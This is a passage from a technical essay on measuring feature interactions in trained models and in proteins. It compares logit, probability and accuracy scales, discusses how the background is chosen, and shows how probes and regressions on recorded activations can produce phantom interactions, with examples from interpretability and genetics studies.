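Carlson and colleagues compare each mutation's rank on its own with its rank alongside a second mutation, which avoids estimating the curve. If all effects pass through one rising curve, mutations keep the same rank order in every background. The test cannot detect interactions too small to change the order, and noise scrambles the ranks where the curve is flat. It also assumes a single hidden score. For a trained model with almost no measurement noise, even a small change in order is evidence against a single shared curve.

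### Output metrics for language models

Experimenters usually measure a language model's output as a logit difference, a log probability, a probability, accuracy or loss. The loss is the log probability of the right answer with its sign reversed. Accuracy is 1 if the right answer has the highest score and 0 otherwise. The table shows I when two features each add 2 to the logit difference and there are only two answers:

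| Metric | Start at −5 | Start at −3 | Start at −1 | Start at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | +0.18 | +0.24 | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| Log probability | −0.22 | −0.74 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Loss | +0.22 | +0.74 | +0.74 | +0.22 |
| Accuracy | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

When the output is measured by accuracy, the same two features act as an AND on prompts that start at −3, act as an OR on prompts that start at −1, and appear to have no effect on the other prompts.

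Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree, because it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream. A component can easily add 1 to the logit difference from any starting point, but it can't easily do the same with 20 percentage points of probability. Log probability has a ceiling, so it barely rises once the right answer is the model's top guess, even if the model's confidence keeps growing.

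The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. That sum cancels when one log probability is subtracted from another, so a difference in log probabilities equals the difference in logits. A single log probability still depends on every other answer's logit. Suppose three answers start with equal logits, A adds 2 to the logit of one wrong answer, and B adds 2 to the logit of the other. The effects of A and B are additive in every logit, but the log probability of the right answer gives I = +0.62.

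Layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, can create interactions even in the logit difference. Suppose the stream has length 10 and favours neither answer. A adds 5 in the direction of the right answer, B adds 10 in an unrelated direction, and the original stream and the two additions are all at right angles to each other. Normalization divides by the length of the whole stream, which is 11.2 with A alone and 15 with both, so adding B cuts A's contribution from 0.45 to 0.33. No monotone rescaling of the logit difference removes this interaction, because B changes the logit difference only when A is present. A researcher can test for this kind of interaction by holding the divisor at its value from the unmodified run.

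The logit difference also has a practical floor near zero, because, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn, indiscriminate damage pushes a model towards giving all answers equal probability. If the logit difference falls from 4 to 0 when either of two components is removed, and stays at 0 when both are, then I = +4, as for an AND. The two components may depend on each other, or each removal may just have broken the model. Checking the logits of the individual answers, and whether the model still produces sensible text, helps to distinguish these cases.

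Averaging probabilities across prompts before converting them to logits can reintroduce the nonlinearity that the logit scale removes. Suppose half of the prompts start at a logit difference of −4 and half at +4, and each feature again adds 2. Averaging the logit differences gives I = 0. Averaging the probabilities and then converting to logits gives I = +0.63. The conversion should therefore come before the averaging.

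### Whether removing the curve removes real mechanism

A fitted curve can hide real interactions. In *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) simulated a protein with separate effects at 12 sites, four pairwise interactions of −1 each, and no curve applied to their sum. When they plotted the predictions of an additive fit against the simulated values, the points bent as if the measurement had a limited range. Fitting a curve to correct that bend would have hidden the four interactions. In *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, Reddy and Desai argue that widespread specific interactions can produce regular global patterns, so a curve that fits well need not correspond to a single mechanism.

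One dataset of 65,536 antibody variants has supported both readings. In it, 99.9% of the variants showed no detectable binding to influenza B. Park and colleagues found that adding an S-shaped curve raised the variance explained by the mutations' separate effects from 1% to 97%. In their interpretation, these effects still add up below the detection limit, where the measurements don't show them. Dupic and colleagues, whose data these were, argue that so many non-binding variants often indicate strong interactions, in which several mutations do nothing separately but together allow binding. Measurements at the detection limit can't easily distinguish between these explanations.

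A trained model is more convenient here because a researcher can read the logits even where the probabilities are near zero. Dupic and colleagues advise measuring a curve directly where possible instead of fitting one, and in a trained model the curve is the softmax, which is known exactly. If the features' effects add in the logits but look like an AND in the probabilities, the softmax produced the AND.

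The objection is stronger inside the network, where a curve applied to a sum may be the mechanism being studied. Suppose A and B each contribute 1 to the input of an MLP neuron that responds only to the amount above 1.5. The neuron outputs 0.5 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. A moderation filter might use this kind of response to require both a weapon and an intent to harm. A global-epistasis model fitted to these two features alone would find no specific interaction.

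A third feature, C, can show whether the curve belongs to the neuron or applies to the whole output. Suppose C affects the logit difference by a route that bypasses the neuron. C's effect will change when A and B are present if the curve applies to the whole output, but not if it belongs to the neuron. It makes sense to remove a curve shared by every feature, because it gives little information about any particular pair, but a curve that only a few features pass through is part of how those features interact.

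Dupic and colleagues recommend checking, before transforming data, whether effects should already add on the original scale, whether the outputs lie within the measurable range, whether a specific interaction explains the curvature, and whether the transformation allows a simpler model.

This dispute doesn't affect sign interactions, in which one feature reverses the direction of another's effect, because a shared rising curve can't produce such reversals. In *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, Metzger, Park and colleagues (2024) analysed 160,000 variants of a protein that switches genes on, using a scale on which effects add to the log odds. About half of the variance from interactions involved one amino acid reversing the average effect of another.

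### A procedure

Analysts should fix the scale before looking at the contrast, since by trying enough transformations they can make a removable interaction positive, negative or zero. The logit difference suits questions about how a model combines two features, while probability suits questions about consequences, such as how often a filter raises an alarm. For the latter, the +0.28 in the opening example is a real effect that a user would notice. Sadowski and colleagues caution that a transformed scale isn't necessarily the right one just because it removes an interaction.

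The next step is to repeat the calculation on a second scale. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends this for drug combinations when the right scale is uncertain, with logits as the default for outcomes that have a floor and a ceiling. For a model that starts out favouring the wrong answer, probability and log probability are useful extra checks. Over that range, they curve in opposite directions as functions of the logit, so effects that simply add in logits appear as interactions of opposite sign on the two scales. When the right answer is already likely, both curves flatten, and agreement between them adds little evidence of an interaction.

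The write-up should give all four outputs, the value of I on each scale, whether I has the same sign on every scale, and whether either feature reverses the other's effect by more than the measurement error. In the opening example, I is 0 in logits, +0.28 in probability and −0.46 in log probability, so its sign depends on the scale. Neither feature reverses the other's effect.

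## Choosing the background against which effects are measured

The interaction contrast for features A and B can depend on a third feature, C. Take the rule

Y = AB − 2ABC

where each letter is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Without C, the output is AB, which is an AND, so I = +1. With C, the output is AB − 2AB = −AB, so I = −1. In a moderation filter, A might be a weapon, B an intent to harm and C a sign that the message is fiction. A weapon and an intent together would raise the alarm score by 1 in an ordinary message and lower it by 1 in a story.

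No strictly increasing rescaling of the output can remove this reversal, because Y11 is the highest of the four outputs when C is absent and the lowest when C is present.

If C is present in a fraction r of inputs, the average contrast is

(1 − r) × (+1) + r × (−1) = 1 − 2r

The interaction is +0.8 at r = 0.1, 0 at r = 0.5 and −0.8 at r = 0.9. So the same mechanism can produce a positive interaction, a negative one or none, depending on the background (the rest of the model's state).

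### Three choices of background

A single-reference interaction is measured with every other feature fixed in one chosen state, as when biochemists compare mutants of a protein with one natural "wild-type" sequence. An equal-average interaction is the unweighted mean of the contrast over every possible combination of the other features. A frequency-weighted interaction is a mean over the same combinations, each weighted by how often it occurs.

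The table applies these choices to the example. A row with one feature gives the effect of adding it. B's rows would match A's.

| Features | Others absent | Others present | Equal average | Others at frequency 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0 | +0.08 |
| C | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.02 |
| A and B | +1 | −1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| A and C | 0 | −2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| A, B and C | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The three-way term in the last row is the contrast for A and B when C is present minus the same contrast when C is absent. It is the same in every column because the example has no other features to serve as background.

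An ablation study usually measures the effects in the "others present" column. On an input with C, ablation would give a damage contrast of +1 for A and B, which looks like backup. Adding A and B to an input without C would show an AND.

In a language model, the state in which all other features are absent may never occur naturally. If a model has 1,000 other features, each independently present in 1% of inputs, only about 4 inputs in 100,000 contain none of them. In practice, the reference is usually a real prompt.

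### Formulas and conversions

Möbius inversion gives the interactions relative to a single reference. Let S be a set of features and Y(T) the output when the features in T are present and all others are absent. Then

I_ref(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × Y(T)

where |S| is the number of features in S. For a pair, this is the familiar contrast, Y(AB) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(none). In the example, only Y(AB) = 1 and Y(ABC) = −1 differ from zero, so I_ref(AB) = 1 and I_ref(ABC) = −1 − 1 = −2. These are the coefficients in the original rule. Jansma (2025), in *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems*, explains the name: the output is a sum of contributions from all subsets of the features present, and the formula inverts that sum to recover each contribution.

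The Walsh-Hadamard transform gives the equal averages. It codes each feature as +1 when present and −1 when absent. For n features in total,

f(S) = (1/2^n) × sum over all 2^n states of (output × product of the codes of the features in S)

The equal-average interaction is 2^|S| × f(S). For A and B, the two nonzero outputs are +1 and −1, and both have weight +1, so they cancel and the interaction is 0. For A and C, the weights are −1 and +1, so the weighted sum is −2. Dividing by 8 gives f = −0.25, and multiplying by 4 gives an interaction of −1.

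Dupic and colleagues work through an AND function, where the pair's coefficient is 1 with 0/1 coding and 0.25 with ±1 coding. This factor of 4 is easy to overlook, so comparing published coefficients requires checking their coding first.

Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, show that single-reference interactions, equal averages and regression coefficients are all weighted versions of this transform. If the other features occur independently, one rule converts reference interactions into averages:

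average for S = I_ref(S) + sum over larger sets L containing S of I_ref(L) × (product of the frequencies of the extra features)

For A and B, this gives 1 + r × (−2) = 1 − 2r. This is the "others absent" value when r is 0, the equal average when r is 0.5, and the "others present" value when r is 1. The reverse conversion puts a minus sign in front of each frequency, so converting the equal average of 0 back to the "others absent" value gives 0 − 0.5 × (−2) = +1. Both conversions require the larger interactions, so a published list of pair interactions isn't enough to change the background.

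Geneticists needed similar conversions between physiological and statistical effects. According to *Current Applications of Models of Genetic Effects with Interactions Across the Genome*, the traditional statistical models couldn't use one genotype as their reference, because that amounts to fitting a regression to a single point. Álvarez-Castro and Carlborg therefore wrote new formulae that express both kinds of effect in the same notation, so that one can be converted into the other. *How To Perform Meaningful Estimates of Genetic Effects* used their model, NOIA, to convert population estimates from a breeding cross into effects relative to one individual. Changing the reference individual changed the size, and even the sign, of some effects.

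Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, treat all three choices as one family. The analyst picks a background distribution in which positions vary independently, and a single reference is the special case that puts all the probability on one sequence. They fitted a model with pairwise interactions to binding data for nearly all 160,000 variants at four positions of the protein GB1. They then rewrote its coefficients for four background distributions, one covering all variants equally and three covering different groups of strong binders. This didn't change the model's predictions, but when they deleted the pairwise terms, each version predicted best for variants from its own distribution. Separate effects are thus most useful in backgrounds like those where the researcher measured them.

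### Reversals in real proteins

Poelwijk and colleagues analysed binding energies for a protein and the short peptide it binds. Earlier experiments had measured all eight combinations of three mutations, two in the protein and one in the peptide. The contrast for the two protein mutations is −0.70 kilocalories per mole with the original peptide and +0.96 with the mutated peptide. The equally weighted average of the two is +0.13, about the size of its measurement error, because two real interactions of opposite sign nearly cancel, as in the three-feature example.

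The peptide mutation's effect also reverses, from weakening binding by 2.22 with the original protein to strengthening it by 1.54 when one of the protein mutations is present. Poelwijk and colleagues conclude that the mutation isn't a general determinant of binding strength, although it would appear to be one in an experiment on the original protein alone.

In another of their datasets, on four mutations in a potassium channel, the choice of background changes the whole picture. The table gives the average size of the interactions, ignoring sign, in the energy needed to open the channel:

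| Mutations involved | Single reference | Equal average |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6.94 | 1.63 |
| Two | 7.91 | 1.98 |
| Three | 11.08 | 1.79 |
| Four | 19.07 | 19.07 |

Poelwijk and colleagues interpret the averages as evidence that the four sites act as a unit, but the reference state may also be distorting the single-reference terms. The unmutated channel, whose energy enters every one of those terms, has an energy of −1.97, while the other 15 variants range from −5.05 to −13.57. The single effects are all negative, the pair terms all positive, the three-way terms all negative and the four-way term positive. One unusually high reference output would produce that pattern of signs even if the other 15 were perfectly additive. An unusual prompt could produce the same pattern in an ablation study, because the intact model's output enters every contrast.

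### Population and physiological measures with opposite signs

Suppose the filter usually sees ordinary messages, so that r = 0.1. The frequency-weighted interaction is +0.8, but an experiment on a fictional message gives −1. Both results are correct, but the first is an average over the messages the filter sees, while the second applies to a fictional message.

Misevic, Kouyos and Bonhoeffer (2009), in *Predicting the Evolution of Sex on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, note that such disagreements are easy to construct in genetics. They simulated populations with six genes. Their physiological measure is the curvature of log fitness as mutations accumulate, fitted to all 64 possible genotypes, while their population measure fits the same curve only to the genotypes present, weighted by frequency. They used both to predict whether sexual reproduction would spread, which depends on the interactions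 that exist in the population. In infinitely large populations, the population measure was one of the two most accurate predictors across different kinds of fitness landscape, although no predictor did well on complex ones. Adding genes with no effect on fitness made the population measure biased and less accurate but did not affect the physiological measure.

Correlation between the pair and the background can also reverse the sign. Suppose A and B occur independently, each in 10% of inputs, while C occurs in 90% of the inputs with both and 10% of the rest. C's overall frequency is about 0.11, so averaging the contrast over C gives +0.78. Averaging the recorded outputs for each combination of A and B instead gives 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8, because C usually accompanies the pair. The positive figure predicts the average result of setting A and B in a randomly chosen input, while the negative one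 describes the inputs as they occur.

### The dispute over reference-based analysis

Protein researchers disagree about whether single-reference methods exaggerate interactions. Park and colleagues analysed their 20 datasets with a "reference-free" method, which measures every effect relative to the average of all variants. Their models, which included separate effects, pairwise interactions and the S-shaped output curve, explained a median of 96% of the variance in held-out data, and at least 92% in every dataset. Adding three-way interactions raised the share by a median of only 2 percentage points.

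For comparison, they calculated effects relative to the wild type by direct subtraction and used these effects to predict variants with more mutations. The models explained a median of less than 20% of the variance, whether they included only single effects or added pairs, or pairs and triples. They concluded that proteins are simpler than reference-based studies had suggested.

Dupic and colleagues replied that most of the original studies had fitted models with 0/1 coding to all the data by least squares, which minimises the total squared error, instead of using direct subtraction. Switching from 0/1 to ±1 coding changes the coefficients, but a model with interactions up to a given size can still express the same functions. The two fits therefore make identical predictions, and either set of coefficients can be calculated from the other. Dupic and colleagues confirmed this on a simulated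 protein with 12 variable sites, including with noisy and missing data, and on one of the antibody datasets. They argue that only the interpretation of the coefficients differs.

The equivalence fails if the fit penalises large coefficients, as Park and colleagues' fits did, but they report that the penalty doesn't explain the simplicity they found.

In the version they published later in 2024, Park and colleagues argue against the least-squares approach. For an AND measured from the state with neither feature, the true single effects are 0 and the interaction is 1, but a least-squares fit of separate effects gives each feature an effect of 0.5. The fit explains 67% of the variance whichever state is the reference, although the true effects measured from a single reference change with that choice. Park and colleagues therefore call the regression estimates biased. Dupic and colleagues had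 already conceded that estimates of reference-based coefficients are often less accurate and biased.

The three-feature example shows how both sides can be right. A least-squares fit with all the single and pair terms explains 75% of the variance over the eight outputs, and its predictions are the same in either coding. Its AB coefficient is 0, the equally weighted average of the AB contrasts with and without C, although the contrast without C is +1. Poelwijk and colleagues give the general rule that, with complete data, the highest-order interactions in such a fit equal the background averages. An analyst who reads the AB coefficient as the contrast in the reference state will therefore misread it, even with 0/1 coding.

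The remaining disagreement is about which interactions matter. Dupic and colleagues simulated a protein whose three-way terms had the same total size as its separate effects, yet adding those terms to the model barely raised the variance explained. In one antibody dataset, some five-way coefficients reached 0.5, with an estimated error of about 0.005. They argue that single-reference effects are the relevant ones for an antibody that evolves step by step from a known starting sequence, and that averaged effects suit populations that keep mixing their genes. Park and colleagues accept that reference-based analysis can suit studies of a few mutations close to one chosen protein, but advise caution because measurement noise can look like interaction.

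Reference-based models are still used. *Biophysical trade-offs in antibody evolution are resolved by conformation-mediated epistasis* fitted them to several properties of an antibody and found that some properties needed only pairwise terms, while others needed three-way terms.

### How noise grows with the number of features

Beentjes and Khamseh (2020), in *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning*, point out that an interaction among k features combines 2^k average outputs. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the variances add, and the interaction's error is

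σ × 2^(k/2)

The noise is 2σ for a pair of features, 2.8σ for three and 5.7σ for five. The interaction doesn't have to grow with the number of features, so the noise can eventually exceed it.

Averaging equally over backgrounds reduces the error for interactions among few features. If a study measures all 2^n combinations of n features, the error of an averaged interaction among k of them is σ × 2^(k − n/2). For ten features, a pair's error is 0.125σ, compared with 2σ from a single reference. The binding data follow both formulas closely. Errors from a single reference are 0.07 to 0.15 for one mutation, 0.16 to 0.19 for two and 0.25 for three. The averaged errors are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.25, respectively.

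The gain comes from the extra measurements. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, so the full design takes 1,024 measurements. An experimenter who used that many on the four outputs of one pair in one background would also get an error of 0.125σ, but the full design uses the same 1,024 measurements for all 45 pairs.

In a trained model run with fixed settings, a researcher can measure even a five-way interaction on one prompt almost exactly. Using different prompts for different combinations of features adds noise. Suppose logit differences vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, and each combination has 100 prompts. The standard error is then 0.2 for each average, 0.4 for a pair contrast and 1.1 for a five-way interaction. Using the same prompts for every combination cancels any amount that a prompt adds equally to the logit difference under every combination.

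### Backgrounds for a trained model

An experimenter can vary the prompt, which changes the other features, or remove other components, which changes the rest of the network. Let r be the share of prompts in which C is present, and s the probability that an experimenter leaves C in place:

| Background | Question about A and B | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One clean prompt | Do they interact in this computation? | −1 with C, +1 without C |
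| A set of prompts | How do they interact, on average, for inputs like these? | 1 − 2r |
| Prompts with C, other components removed at random | How do they interact, on average, when other parts may be missing? | 1 − 2s |

Measuring effects on a single prompt is enough to explain a single output. If a filter wrongly blocked a particular story, the contrast on that story is the relevant number, even if the contrast would have the opposite sign on most messages.

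A set of prompts supports a broader claim, but the result depends on the mix of prompts. In a balanced test set where half of the prompts contain C, the interaction between A and B averages exactly 0, although A and B interact in every prompt. To estimate the average in ordinary use, a researcher needs to sample prompts from that use or weight the prompts to match its frequencies.

Removing other components at random can reveal interactions that don't appear in the intact model. Suppose any one of three attention heads is enough to produce the right answer. While the third head is in place, removing one or both of the others does no harm, so their contrast I is 0. Once the third is removed, the other two behave as an OR, with I = −1. An experimenter who tests pairs only in the intact model would conclude that these heads don't interact.

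Removing too many components can hide an interaction that is present in the working model. Poelwijk and colleagues warn against averaging over all variants of a protein, because most of them wouldn't work at all. Likewise, if an experimenter removes each of 100 components with probability 0.5, about 96% of the resulting models lose between 40 and 60 of them. Suppose A and B have an interaction of +1 that also requires ten other components. All ten survive in only 1 of 1,024 backgrounds, so the average interaction is about 0.001. A low removal rate keeps the backgrounds closer to the working model. Shapley interaction indices weight the same backgrounds differently again. A report should also specify the replacement values in an ablation and the second prompt in activation patching, since both are part of the experimental conditions.

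To test how much the choice matters, a researcher can calculate the contrast in each background and look at all the values before averaging. In the example with r = 0.5, the mean is 0 but every value is +1 or −1, so both the range and the share of positive values show the reversal. But if the sign reverses in only 5% of backgrounds, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of missing every reversal, and a researcher needs about 60 backgrounds to bring that chance below 5%.

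The next step is to find out what separates the positive from the negative values. The researcher can sort the prompts by a suspected feature, then add or remove that feature while holding the rest of the prompt's state fixed. If C is responsible, the contrast for A and B will change by the three-way term, here −2. The researcher can then reweight the saved contrasts without new runs. For instance, a finding of +0.8 at r = 0.1 would become −0.2 if C's frequency rose to 0.6.

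## Testing with probes and regressions on recorded activations

The contrasts so far assume that a researcher can set A and B at will. Often the researcher has only recordings of the model's activations and outputs on a large collection of text. Two tests for interactions work on such recordings. One trains a probe to detect a combination of features, and the other regresses the output on the two features and their product. Both take little compute because they don't change the model, but both can produce false positives and miss real interactions.

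### The two procedures

To probe for a combination such as A XOR B, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Label each input for A and for B, and work out the combination's label from those two.
2. Choose inputs so that each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the data.
3. Run the model and record the activations at one layer and one token position.
4. Train a linear classifier on part of the data. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold.
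5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the remaining inputs.

If the test worked as intended, high accuracy would show that the model had combined A and B into something new by that layer.

The regression uses the same labels but predicts the model's output, such as a logit difference:

Y = β0 + βA·A + βB·B + βAB·AB + error

With features coded as 0 and 1, the product coefficient βAB is again the interaction contrast I, now calculated from the average output for each combination of feature values. The researcher checks whether βAB differs from zero by more than sampling error. If the test worked as intended, a nonzero coefficient would show that A's effect on the output depends on B.

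### What a linear probe gets for free

Suppose the model stores A and B along separate directions, and each feature adds 1 along its own direction when present. A probe that adds the two readings gets 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one and 2 with both. A threshold of 1.5 makes the probe a perfect AND detector, and a threshold of 0.5 makes it a perfect OR detector. Because the probe's threshold computes the AND or OR, the probe can succeed even if the model never combines the two features.

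XOR is harder, and no linear probe can detect it perfectly from a representation in which the features simply add. The probe's score would have to be above the threshold when only A or only B is present, and below it when neither or both are. But when the features add, the scores for A alone and B alone have the same total as the scores for neither and both, and two numbers above a threshold can't have the same total as two numbers below it.

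A probe can score well on XOR without computing it. An OR classifier agrees with XOR on three of the four combinations of two features, so it scores 75% on balanced data. An XOR probe therefore has to beat 75% rather than 50%. On unbalanced data, the score to beat is 1 minus the frequency of the rarest combination. If features A and B occur independently, each in 1% of inputs, an OR classifier scores 99.99%. Reporting accuracy separately for each combination exposes the problem, because the OR classifier is wrong on every input that contains both features.

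A researcher can also calculate I from the probe's raw score, before the threshold. For the AND probe above, I = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the activations it reads are additive.

A single neuron that responds only to a combination is better evidence of an interaction, because the nonlinearity is in the model rather than in the probe. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for such neurons in language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It probed for 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", using phrases that share only one of the words as negative examples. Many individual neurons separated the phrase from the negative examples almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also fired for many unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three neurons from one layer separated "social security" from nearly everything else.

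Gurnee and colleagues describe how a probe on several neurons can mislead. A model might have separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A probe on all three would pick out living female soccer players, although no neuron represents that combination.

### The XOR experiments

An additive representation can't support a perfect XOR probe, so a successful probe looks like strong evidence that the model computes the XOR. In 2024, an interpretability researcher ran experiments to refute a colleague's suggestion that language models represent the XOR of features even when they have no obvious use for it, but the results supported the suggestion.

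One experiment used 3,000 statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing "not", with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes read the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14, at the full stop that ends each statement. A probe detected the XOR of whether the speaker is Alice and whether the statement contains "not" with near-perfect accuracy, although the two features have no natural connection. Other arbitrary pairs gave similar results, including whether a random text was followed by "true" or "false" and whether the next word was "banana" or "shed".

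Another version of the experiment split the statements into negated and unnegated groups and subtracted each group's average activation from the activations in that group. Linear probes could then no longer detect negation, but they could still detect the XOR of negation and speaker.

The researcher then shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which erases what the model has learned but keeps the distribution of weights. Probes could still read the speaker and the negation, but the XOR probe no longer beat the 75% accuracy of an OR classifier.

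Each probe in these experiments took 5,120 activations as input but was trained on only about 2,400 statements. It could therefore fit almost any labelling of the training data, so only held-out accuracy is informative. Held-out accuracy was also flawed, because the random split could put a statement in the training set and its negation in the test set. In a preliminary attempt on a different model, another researcher's probes reached above 90% accuracy for speaker and for the sentiment of a product review, but no more than 75% for the XOR of the two.

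### Explanations for readable XORs

Models may compute these combinations because they are useful. Negation flips the meaning of what follows, so a model might routinely compute the XOR of "not" with other features. Usefulness is a less plausible explanation for the XOR of "true" and "banana". A related explanation is that early layers compute many combinations in advance because they cannot determine which ones later layers will need.

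Interference could also explain why a probe can decode A XOR B. Suppose an attention head helps to carry both A and B. When both are present, they compete for the head's attention, which slightly changes A's representation. This change appears only when A and B occur together, so it acts as a weak AND signal. Since A XOR B equals A + B − 2AB, a probe can compute XOR from the two features and this signal. If the signal has size 0.1, the probe needs a weight of −20 on it, which works as long as the signal exceeds the noise.

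*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how easily such signals arise. Newgas trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, exactly three of which were active at a time. The network had only 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. Each neuron was a ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Every neuron contributed to every answer, and each neuron's input weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, in no discernible pattern.

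For any pair of inputs, the neurons then fall into four groups. With a constant of 0.05 added to each total, and the other inputs ignored, their outputs are:

| Neuron's weights | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for A and B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Positive for A, negative for B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative for A, positive for B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
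| Negative for A and B | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the top and bottom rows, subtracting the two middle rows and multiplying the result by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. Adding 6.67 times each middle row to −13.33 times the bottom row gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is XOR. Other weights give any other logical function of the pair. The remaining inputs add noise, which averages out over many neurons if few inputs are active.

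A similar readout worked when Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, so a probe can find a combination that no training produced. The XOR disappeared in the shuffled LLaMA model, but there the signals have to stay intact through many shuffled layers, whereas the toy network's random layer receives clean, separate inputs. In another small simulation with ten random layers, XOR became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Training may create that redundancy in a language model, and ordinary nonlinear steps could then leave traces of many feature pairs. This would explain both results, but nobody has shown that it happens in LLaMA.

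Readable XORs also affect probes for single features. If a researcher trains a probe for A only on inputs without B, A and A XOR B have identical labels, so the probe may learn a mixture of the two, even though their labels are opposite on inputs with B. Newgas points out that reading XOR requires larger weights than reading A. Most training methods penalise large weights, so the probe should favour A, which may be why such probes often still work on new data.

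### Readable but unused

A combination that the model computed during training may still have no influence on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists several reasons why an accurate probe may not reveal what a model uses. The probe may have found a correlated property, later layers may ignore the information, or the probe may be flexible enough to fit noise. Studies from 2025 and 2026 that compare probes with interventions mostly concern single properties, but the same objections apply to probes for combinations.

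Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image model to count objects. They probed its activations for the count and also used activation patching, copying in activations from an image with a different number of objects. In the final layers, probes on the image patches that contained objects predicted the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes on the same patches were much less accurate, yet copying the activations of a single patch could change the answer from 1 to 2. Probe accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to which activations affect the model's answer.

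Huang and Chang suggest that attention reads the object patches in the middle layers but no longer does by the end. If so, the count in the final object patches is left over from earlier processing.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked 16,384 SAE features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the answer. The top 100 features on the two lists had only 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

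The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other. Some gap is also expected because one ranking selects features for their effect on the answer. Still, a feature's alignment with the probe poorly predicted its effect on the model's behaviour.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) reports a sharper separation for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. Removing features that mattered only to the probe cut its score from 103 to 41 without changing any next tokens. Removing features that mattered only to the next token changed it every time and barely moved the probe's score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed a quarter of the next tokens.

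*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that probes could read many task variables from a model that solves Sudoku and mazes, but removing the probes' directions had about as much effect as removing random directions.

### How a regression produces a phantom interaction

A regression on the output avoids part of this problem, because a combination gets a nonzero coefficient only if it is related to the output. That relation may not be causal, however.

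Suppose a moderation filter's alarm, Y, equals a feature C that is active exactly when a message mentions a weapon (A) and expresses an intent to harm (B). A regression of Y on A, B and AB fits perfectly, with coefficients of 0, 0 and 1. Whether the AB coefficient reflects a real interaction depends on where C comes from.

- **The model computes C from A and B.** C might mean "armed threat". Adding a weapon to a message that expresses an intent to harm activates C and raises the alarm, so A and B do interact, with C as an intermediate step.
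- **C enters separately.** Every message with both features might come from one police archive, and C might be the archive's standard header. Adding a weapon to another message does nothing, so the interaction is a phantom.

The recorded activations are the same whether C is a header or a feature the model computes from A and B. Adding C to the regression doesn't distinguish these cases. If C and the interaction term AB are identical on every input, the regression can't separate their effects. If they differ on a few inputs, the coefficient moves from AB to C in both cases. This correctly removes a spurious interaction if C is a header, but it also removes a real one if the model computes C from A and B.

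Changing A and watching the output distinguishes the two cases if the change comes at a layer before the model computes C. If it comes later, the alarm won't respond, and a real interaction will look spurious.

C doesn't have to match the combination exactly. If C adds a fixed amount to the output and A and B have no effect of their own, the regression finds

I = (effect of C) × (P11 − P10 − P01 + P00)

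where P11 is the fraction of inputs with both A and B that also contain C, and so on. If C accompanies 90% of inputs with both features and 10% of all others, an effect of 1 produces a phantom interaction of 0.8. There is no phantom if C's frequency depends on only one of the features, or if each feature raises it by a fixed amount.

Imperfect measurement can also make two features appear to interact when they don't. Suppose the output depends only on whether a message mentions a weapon, which 10% of messages do. A and B are now two SAE features that both track weapon mentions, each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When both are active, the message mentions a weapon 90% of the time. When only one is active, the figure is 10%, and when neither is, 0.1%. The contrast is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.70, which looks like an AND between two features, although the output depends on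 a single property of the message.

### A retracted result in genetics

Geneticists have met this problem in practice. Many studies measure markers instead of reading the whole genome. Markers are variants at selected positions that tend to be inherited with nearby variants, so a marker may be an imperfect proxy for the variant that affects a trait.

In 2014, Gibran Hemani and colleagues reported in *Nature* that pairs of genetic variants interact to influence how active human genes are. They studied 846 people and 7,339 measures of gene activity, and 30 of the pairs passed a strict test in two other groups of people.

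Later that year, Wood, Tuke and colleagues (*Another explanation for apparent epistasis*, 2014) replicated many of the interactions in whole genomes from 450 people, but in each case a single third variant explained the whole effect. Replication did not rule out this explanation because the new data had the same correlations between neighbouring variants.

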